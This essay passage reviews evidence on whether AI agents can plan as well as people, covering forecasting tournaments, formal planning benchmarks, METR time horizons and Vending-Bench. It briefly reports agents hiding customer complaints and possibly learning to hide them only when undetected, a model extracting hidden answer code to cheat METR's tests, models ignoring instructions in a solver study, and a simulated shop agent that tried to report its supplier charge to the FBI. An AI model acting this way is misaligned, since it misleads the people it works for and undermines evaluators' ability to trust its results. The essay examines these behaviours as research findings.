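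A bigger problem is that the scores cover only people, nearly all of whom lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so they can't show how much ability far beyond the human range would help. Barak and Edelman answer with an idea from computer science. A computer that passes a fairly low threshold is *universal*, meaning that it can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They think humanity passed a similar threshold with language, after which the resources of the whole society mattered more than the power of any single brain. They therefore see no reason to expect a second leap. But two universal computers can differ a millionfold in speed, and a planner that takes a million years to produce a plan is of no practical use.

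### Replanning, speed and copies

People can do well over a year without being able to predict a year ahead. Someone who checks the forecast every morning will carry an umbrella on most of the rainy days in November, although no forecaster could have predicted those days in January. In the lamp example, an agent that measures demand afresh each month starts again from an error of 1% and is never more than 2% out before its next decision. In this way, a modest lead in short-range prediction could add up to much better results over a year. Bratman's partial plans work similarly.

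Replanning helps only with decisions that the planner can revisit. If the founder signs a five-year lease in January, she is relying on a forecast of the fifth year, and revising her plan every month won't release her from the lease. A good planner will avoid such commitments where it can, but some of the most important strategic decisions, such as building a factory or entering a war, are hard to undo.

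Barak and Edelman could also reply that the firm with the human executive can replan just as often, since its AI staff can measure demand every month. But then it is hard to say what the executive is for. Their own footnote on chess gives them little support. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and Barak and Edelman presume this is because the human would be superfluous. They expect business to be different because it is less predictable than chess. But unpredictability makes the program's task harder without giving the person anything to contribute.

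The all-AI firm has other advantages that don't depend on foresight. It can decide in minutes and copy its best manager into every branch. Barak and Edelman themselves argue that people generally get further by combining their efforts than by individual brilliance. They say Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work, not because he was cleverer. Critics can reply that, by the same argument, a thousand copies of an agent that share one set of notes could be formidable even if each plans no better than an ordinary manager.

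Speed matters more when a firm has to make strategic decisions often. If it makes two a year, an executive who spends a week on each barely delays it. If its rivals change course every day, she will slow the firm down, and her colleagues will be tempted to stop consulting her.

### Distant goals without distant foresight

Barak and Edelman also think that training will tend to produce short-term systems. Suppose a system in training gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward in 0.95^10, or about 60%, of tasks with ten steps, but in only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of tasks with a hundred, so it gets very little feedback on long tasks. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try another move, but the founder's agent can't go back to March and make a different decision. Companies therefore have good reason to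 train on shorter tasks.

Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained with a separate reward for each task should try to do well only on its current task. They imagine a programming system that is rewarded when its code passes a test, and that later has to write the tests as well. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and collect easy rewards from then on. They think it wouldn't, because its training never rewarded its total across tasks.

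Critics have described how a company could accidentally train its agents to plan further ahead, whether or not long-range plans are good for business. Suppose a company trains shop agents on weekly sales and discovers months later that some of them hid customers' complaints to improve the figures. If the company marks those cases as failures and trains the agents again, they may learn to stop hiding complaints. But they may instead learn to hide complaints only when nobody will find out later, which requires looking much further ahead than a week.

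Barak and Edelman accept in a footnote that training on short tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals, though they expect avoiding this to be easier than giving the right goals to a system designed for the long term. The critics' scenario also doesn't refute their main claim, since an agent with a distant goal might still be no better than a person at reaching it. But it weakens the reassurance they draw from that claim, because people could face AI systems with distant goals even if nobody has a commercial reason to build them.

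### How AI systems do against skilled forecasters

Nobody has compared the two firms directly. Forecasting tournaments test one skill that strategy requires, judging what is likely to happen, and they have changed a lot since 2022.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI forecasters, or "bots", with a team of ten professionals. In spring 2026 both sides answered 99 questions about politics, business, technology and other subjects that resolved between January and May. One typical question for the bots was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combined the best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be chance.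 In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03.

The four earlier rounds hardly suggested this. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses up to May, gives the bots' scores as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03, so if anything they were getting worse. In the spring results, Metaculus also ranked everyone individually by total score on the 99 questions, and nine of the ten professionals still placed above every bot.

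Other results are more favourable to AI. ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of prediction. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and need more judgement than extending a data series. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

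In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like "exhibition results" than strict contests. It attributes AI's success mainly to speed and capacity rather than better judgement. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take the essay's author a week, and Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

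Professional forecasters use language models too, so these contests may already be close to the one that Barak and Edelman had in mind. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The spring result may therefore be closer to a draw between AI and people with AI than between AI and people alone. Where accuracy is about equal, price matters. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI company, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

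### From months to years

All of these questions resolved within months, but Barak and Edelman's argument is about years. They expect AI to do best at short range and lose its lead as the horizon grows, so they would predict a strong AI result at four months. Their argument would be weaker if AI systems did as well or better, relative to people, on questions about 2030 and 2035. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

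A tie between AI systems and superforecasters is also hard to interpret. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that even a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so researchers can only compare forecasters with one another. A tie may mean that both groups are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, which would support Barak and Edelman's view. Or it may mean that the AI systems are passing the human level and will keep improving, which would count against that view, at least at that range.

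Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill therefore improves forecasts even when they are made most of a year ahead. There may still be a limit to how far ahead people can forecast, but on these questions it must lie well beyond the 15 days or so at which weather forecasts become random.

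Strategy also needs conditional forecasts, such as how many lamps the founder will sell next year if she cuts the price. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to the agenda's author expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Shops that cut their prices may be the ones already in trouble, so poor sales after price cuts wouldn't show that the cuts caused them.

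Long-range forecasting is hard to test without waiting decades for the results. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only people. Asking an AI system to "predict" the past doesn't work well either, because it may have read about the outcome in training, and AI systems are bad at pretending not to know something. For questions about cause and effect, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it made. This lets them cover centuries of game time, but a game leaves out most of the people whose unpredictability Barak and Edelman's argument depends on.

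## The view that capable agents can match human planning

Nobody can yet say whether people or AI systems plan better over decades, but most human planning is less ambitious. The founder, for example, has to get stock from a supplier to her customers in the right order and on time. People who think AI agents can match her at this argue that agency consists of ordinary abilities, which machines can have too. They can also point to tests in which language models find plans hundreds of steps long.

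### Agency as a set of abilities

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe agency in terms of seven capacities rather than a single defining property. A system can have each capacity to a greater or lesser degree. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, though it can't plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start itself when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is.

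The table applies their list to the founder's agent.

| Capacity | What it involves | The founder's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available actions | Partial. It has a record and a list of tools, but its information about the storeroom comes from other people's reports. |
| Goal-directedness | Having or acquiring goals and using resources to pursue them | The founder supplies the final goal. The agent sets subgoals. |
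| Expectation | Assigning expected values to possible actions | Partial. It can estimate what a price cut would earn, but may act without doing so. |
| Decision-making | Selecting an action and starting it | Present. It chooses each request to a tool. |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time | Present, though only tests can show how well it does this. |
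| Learning | Noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations | Partial. Its notes affect later steps, but the model stays the same unless somebody retrains it. |
| Autonomy | Using the other six capacities without outside control | Partial. It works alone, within limits that the founder can change. |

Chai and Railton likewise find that people mostly set the goals of current systems, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. They don't think this has to continue, because nothing in the idea of agency requires somebody else to choose the goal. They leave open whether scaling up models will be enough for reliable planning over long periods.

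Chai and Railton's account suggests a reply to the view that an agent needs a life of its own. A company owns property, pursues goals and pays fines, although it has no unified mind. One could object that a company borrows its agency from the people who work there, but they answer that a company can outlive any of its members and that its goals don't reduce to theirs. A company still needs people to act for it, though, so the comparison doesn't show that something with no people in it could be an agent.

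The list is also less demanding than Bratman's account of planning. It requires sequences of actions that serve a goal efficiently, but not a plan that fits with the agent's other plans or that the agent keeps to when a slightly better option appears. If a vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent, then calling the founder's system an agent doesn't show that it plans like a person. Whether it does depends on how far it has each capacity. Researchers have a precise test for one part of planning, finding the steps.

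### A delivery with a checkable plan

Researchers in automated planning, an old branch of AI, write programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. They describe each task in a formal language that leaves nothing to interpretation. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate this with a truck that delivers a package. In a slightly longer version of their example, the truck starts in Lyon and the package in Paris, and the goal is to have the package in London. Roads connect Lyon with Paris and Paris with London. There are three kinds of action, each with *preconditions*, which must hold before it, and *effects*, which hold after it:

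- **Drive.** The truck must be in the first city, and a road must connect it with the second. Afterwards the truck is in the second city.
- **Load.** The truck and the package must be in the same city. Afterwards the package is in the truck.
- **Unload.** The package must be in the truck. Afterwards it is in the city where the truck is.

The shortest plan has four steps: drive to Paris, load the package, drive to London, and unload it. A checking program starts from the initial situation, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and finally tests whether the goal holds. It would reject a plan that began with loading, because the truck would still be in Lyon. It would also reject a plan that stopped after the second drive, because the package would still be in the truck, even though every action in the plan is possible. If somebody closed the road from Paris to London, no plan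 would work, and a good planner should be able to recognise this.

The checker works without a human judge, and a plan that is plausible but wrong can't pass it. This matters because language models are good at producing plausible text.

### Why researchers concluded that language models couldn't plan

In early tests in 2022 and 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that language models rarely produced a valid plan for such tasks, according to *Planning with Transformers* (2026). One popular test was Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges towers of labelled blocks by moving one block at a time. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the tasks in a commonly used Blocksworld set had at most five blocks, and each could be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

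The models did even worse when the researchers scrambled the names of objects and actions. Replacing "truck" with a random string doesn't change the structure of the task or affect a conventional planning program, but a system that relies on what it learned from text about trucks loses that help. Valmeekam and colleagues inferred that the models relied more on associations between words than on reasoning.

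Attempts to help the models plan had limited success, according to a review by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. Asking a model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only when the prompt closely fitted the problem. Models' plans got worse when they criticised their own work, but improved when a reliable outside checker criticised it. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other programs to plan. Critics attributed the models' poor planning to the lack of any internal model of the world, according to Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*.

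The experiments were sound evidence about the models of the time. They could show that language models in general can't plan only if researchers were also right about why those models failed. If the models were only matching familiar patterns, later models should have kept failing on large new tasks, especially tasks with scrambled names.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues tested this with much harder tasks. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the answers. Besides Blocksworld, the domains included running a lift, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and coordinating rovers on another planet. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each language model got the formal description, two worked examples from other domains, and a single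 attempt without tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. A program checked every plan from the language models.

| System | Type | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planning program | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Planning program | 227 | 227 |
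| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planning program | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small enough that a second attempt at each task might have reversed it. The lead also depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks and Scorpion Maidu only 23, so Scorpion Maidu would have led without that domain. In the rover domain, Scorpion Maidu won by 31 to 16. Using the best of the three planning programs for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any single system did. The result is therefore closer to a draw than a victory, though even a draw would have seemed very unlikely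 two years earlier.

The scrambled tasks are the better test of the critics' explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when random strings replaced the names. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified the puzzle anyway, but only in four of the eight domains. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the rules alone. It solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger where it didn't recognise the puzzle. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a larger share of their successes, so they seem to depend more on familiar words.

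Many of the plans were long, and a plan is valid only if every step is. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 200-step plan correctly only about 13% of the time (0.99^200). To have an even chance, it would need to average no more than one mistake in about 290 steps. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729.

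The models need much more computing power than the planning programs, which typically solve a task within seconds on one ordinary processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at several orders of magnitude.

Language models also lack the guarantees of a conventional planner, which can ensure that any plan it returns is valid and that it will find one if one exists, given enough time and memory. A checking program can catch a language model's invalid plans. But when the model finds no plan, which can happen even when there is an easy one, the checker can't determine whether one exists.

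One remedy is to have the language model translate the problem into formal terms and leave the search to a conventional solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models in this role on scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. In 85% of cases, the models started solving the problem themselves, despite instructions not to. Most of the resulting programs still searched for the answer, so the models' extra work was wasted. But about 9% copied some or all of the model's answer, including any mistakes. When a program only prints that answer, the solver doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

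### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however roundabout. A plan that sent a truck from Paris to Lyon and back before sending it to London would have passed. They think conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, report a more favourable result for their company's Gemini 3 Pro in Blocksworld. They chose tasks where a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

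shortest plan = 2 × (blocks in the way) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

The goal blocks are the blocks that must form the new tower. Moving each block that is in the way takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. In one task, the planner has to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Clearing these ten blocks takes 20 actions, and moving block 3 onto block 16 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

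Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while the two conventional planners began to fail at about 25. It used roughly 47 *tokens* (fragments of text) of reasoning per step of the plan, which suggests that it worked through the towers one by one. However, Bohnet and colleagues gave the conventional planners only 60 seconds, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

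They also describe Gemini's plans as nearly perfect, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. With one goal block per tower, it found a valid plan for about 58% of tasks but the shortest plan for only 21%, so well over half of its valid plans were longer than necessary. It found the shortest plan for only 10% of tasks when each tower had two goal blocks and the planner could no longer treat each block separately. The founder's decisions about price, stock and advertising are harder to separate than towers that a planner can clear without considering the others.

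### Acting step by step, and knowing when to give up

AI agents usually don't write a whole plan before they act. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how well agents plan as they go, using 50 tasks described in ordinary language, each with a hidden formal model. In a hospital task, for example, the agent had to place patients in suitable wards and account for the dirty bed left behind whenever a patient moved. In the *offline* version, the system wrote a complete plan. In the *online* version, it acted one step at a time and could ask about the current situation at any point, but a single impossible action ended the attempt.

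The best score fell from 77.5% offline to 40% online. The online version should have been no harder, since an agent could request the full description, write a complete plan and then execute it. The agents checked the current situation before only 7.3% of their actions. Most failures came from impossible actions, like loading a package in Paris while the truck was still in Lyon. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic didn't help, perhaps because the critic had the same record as the agent and couldn't check the situation itself.

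Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. The systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts, or about 9%, and otherwise went ahead. They hardly ever gave up on a solvable task. An agent like this would lose the founder money. If no payment service would accept her kind of shop, the agent should tell her so instead of spending her budget on product pages.

These figures come from older models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose four that weren't trained to reason at length, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the results don't contradict the success of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They do show that a system that writes plans well can still be bad at recognizing when no plan is possible.

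There is some evidence that these are separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave several language models 1,040 planning questions and looked for the statistical pattern that best explained their answers. Two abilities fitted much better than one. *Operational reasoning* means judging single steps, such as whether the truck can load the package now. *Structural enumeration* means judging what is possible at all, such as whether the package can ever reach London, and whether every route goes through Paris. In their model, the chance of a right answer is the product of two probabilities:

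P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the system's levels of the two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the two terms are 0.5 and 0.2, the system answers correctly 10% of the time. Raising the 0.5 to 0.9 increases this to only 18%.

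Larger models and longer reasoning made agents better at judging single steps, but barely better at judging what was possible. If the same were true of the best models, making them larger would mean that agents pursued impossible goals more skilfully. But the largest models in this study had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, so the pattern may not hold for the best models.

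### Puzzles that people have also tried

Most of these tests compare language models with other programs, which does not directly show whether the models match people. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison. It tests models on five kinds of interactive puzzle that they must solve from pictures. In one, the player turns pieces of pipe until all of them connect to a source. In another, the player places one block per turn to fence in a moving cat before it escapes.

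The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.8% of the puzzles. It solved about half of the cat puzzles but only 21% of those about untangling ropes. Five professional annotators also attempted the easier half of the puzzles, and they did better than the best model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better than the planning programs on written tasks, scored only 4.2% on these visual tasks and solved none of the pipe puzzles. It also scored only 19% on simpler questions about similar pictures, so its low score may reflect trouble reading the pictures rather than poor planning.

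Even so, scores are rising quickly. GPT-5.5 solved 8% of the planning puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19.8%, and Astra later solved nearly 50%. The human advantage with pictures may not last.

### How much of planning these tests cover

Computers probably overtook people some time ago at finding long sequences of steps under known rules. Few people could write out 1,729 instructions for a lift without a mistake. LAMA, which dates from around 2010, solved nearly as many tasks as GPT-5. But its success at such tasks didn't settle whether computers could plan like people, because somebody first had to describe the world to it in a formal language. Language models matter more because they can read the founder's email, work out what she wants, and look for a plan without that translation. The formal tests measure only the search, so they leave out much of what is new about these models.

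They also leave out most of the founder's problem. In the delivery task, driving to London always puts the truck in London. The founder doesn't know what a price cut will do, so she can't write down its effects with the same confidence. The delivery task also has no supplier who stops answering emails, and no goal as vague as "profitable".

The tests even require a model to specify every step in advance, which a sensible human planner avoids. Bratman, for example, left planning his trip from the airport for later. A test of complete plans can't show whether an agent can judge well what to leave open. It also ends once the plan is written, before there is any temptation to abandon it.

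Even so, the results rule out the claim that humans are distinctive because language models can't work out a long plan, or can do so only by repeating familiar examples. The results don't affect arguments based on having a life, a body or accountability. They also don't show that an agent can carry out a good plan when the world departs from the rules the plan assumed.

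## How far agents carry long tasks through

An agent has to deal with problems that arise as it carries out a plan. Suppose the founder's agent plans to order 500 lamps, write a product page and start selling in March. The supplier sends 50, the payment service rejects a password, and a note from February gives the wrong delivery time. The agent has to notice each problem and decide whether the plan can still work, using a record that it has partly replaced with summaries. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with having the skill or knowledge for any single step.

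### How errors add up

Small error rates add up when an agent carries out a long plan, as they do when a model writes one. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 dependent steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete them 90% of the time, and the longest task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693, though the improvement would be hard to notice in any single step.

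This assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it makes a mistake in a share *e* of its steps, and notices and repairs a share *r* of those mistakes, its chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − *e* × (1 − *r*))^*n*

An agent that errs in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. It does as well as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. Getting better at repairing mistakes seems to be part of how agents have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's best-known measure, attributes the gains mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

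An agent can repair only the mistakes it can undo. It can correct the price on a product page, but it can't take back an email offering 2,000 customers a lamp for £1. If half of its mistakes can't be undone, and it still repairs nine in ten of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps falls from 90% to 58%.

One mistake can also cause others, which the formula doesn't account for. If the agent's notes give the supplier's delivery time as one week when it is four, every order that relies on the notes will arrive late. The agent may then carry out each step perfectly and still keep running out of stock all summer.

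### How METR measures task length

Counting steps is awkward because one agent may do in a single step what another does in ten. METR instead measures how long each task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

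chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from eight to sixteen. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, *h* was 2 hours 17 minutes.

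The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The people METR times are also new to each task, so someone who knew the project could often finish much sooner.

Labelling ten thousand photographs isn't a long task, and neither is solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems. METR would count each problem as a one-hour task. METR's time horizon also excludes waiting, such as the months before a shop's sales figures arrive.

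### The latest readings

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* appeared, the longest horizons were a little under two hours and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

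Such estimates rest on few tasks of the right length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of an earlier version of METR's chart, counted only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could significantly lengthen a model's estimated horizon. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs, which AI companies train their models to do. The critique concluded that progress on the chart was unlikely to carry over to other work.

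Cheating made the next estimate even less certain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400), an estimate of very little use because the upper end is over five years of full-time work.

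The first and last of these figures measure different things. A model that finds the answer key has shown skill in overcoming an obstacle, but not that it can do the task. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, all difficult, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length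 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in METR's new task set are estimates, because paying enough professionals to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive. The problem gets worse each time the length doubles.

### Half the time and most of the time

The founder would hardly hand over her accounts to an agent that gets them right half the time. METR therefore also reports an 80% time horizon, which is much shorter. A simple model of compounding error predicts how much shorter it should be. If an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon is

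*h* × log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × *h*

The table compares this prediction with METR's results for two models on its first set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports both horizons for GPT-5, and episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) gives the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
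| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Both models fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and less often on long ones. A curve through GPT-5's two horizons puts its chance of completing an eight-hour task at 26%, compared with 9% under a constant failure rate.

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how well they suit the agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, all six attempts would succeed or all six would fail on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5^6). So GPT-5's success depends heavily on the task, and compounding error explains only part of the pattern.

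If the founder's agent failed by bad luck, she could run it several times and keep the best result. If it always fails at negotiating with suppliers, running it again won't help, but she can learn to do the negotiating herself.

Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks twice as long as GPT-5 could at a 50% success rate, but only two minutes longer at an 80% success rate. Comparing two models isn't enough to show that task length is growing more slowly at the higher success rate, and METR finds very similar trends at both. When METR (2026) re-estimated these task lengths for 14 models using a larger set of tasks, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

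Even an 80% success rate is too low for work that nobody will check. Extrapolating from GPT-5's two horizons would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

### The same kind of agent on real work

Each of METR's tasks comes with complete instructions, and a program can check the answer for most of them. The jobs people give agents at work are often vaguer, and agents do much worse on them.

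OpenAI has published figures on the research jobs its staff give to agents. According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now complete 46% of jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which jobs they hand over as the agents improved, so the figures don't measure the agents' ability alone.

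An agent that can complete week-long METR tasks half the time should succeed at far more than 46% of jobs lasting a few hours. The investor Ramez Naam therefore argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the popular charts are badly misleading. After adjusting in the agents' favour for unclear or impossible jobs, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

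Part of this gap comes from measuring task length differently. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even if the full factor of ten applied, agents would still fall short by a factor of three or four. If their horizon doubled every four months, they would make that up within about eight months. Naam's more important claim is that progress on real work is much slower, so the gap keeps widening. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. But four months is a short period, and success rates on longer jobs have more than doubled since March, so it is too early to say which trend will last.

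In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models as agents on some of the work done at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Agents do worst on tasks where nobody can say exactly what a good result would be. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it.

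### Keeping a business going

Most of a shop's problems take more than a week to appear. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests agents for longer in a simulated business. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and pays $2 a day to keep the machine where it is. It emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Each job is simple, but a full run involves more than 20 million tokens, and a late order one week leaves the machine empty the next.

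Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs. The one person who tried the simulation finished their single run with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with, and every model failed in some runs. A typical failure began when the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. The agent then tried to stock the machine with the missing goods and, instead of waiting a day, strayed further from the task. In one run, Claude declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 charge to the FBI.

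The original mistake in such runs did almost no harm by itself. The agents failed because they didn't repair it (the term *r* in the formula above). Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and the point at which the model's record filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

Andon Labs later built Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year and adds dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished the simulated year with about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, although no person has shown this by playing. The newer models could evidently keep a simple business going for a simulated year, but were far from running it well.

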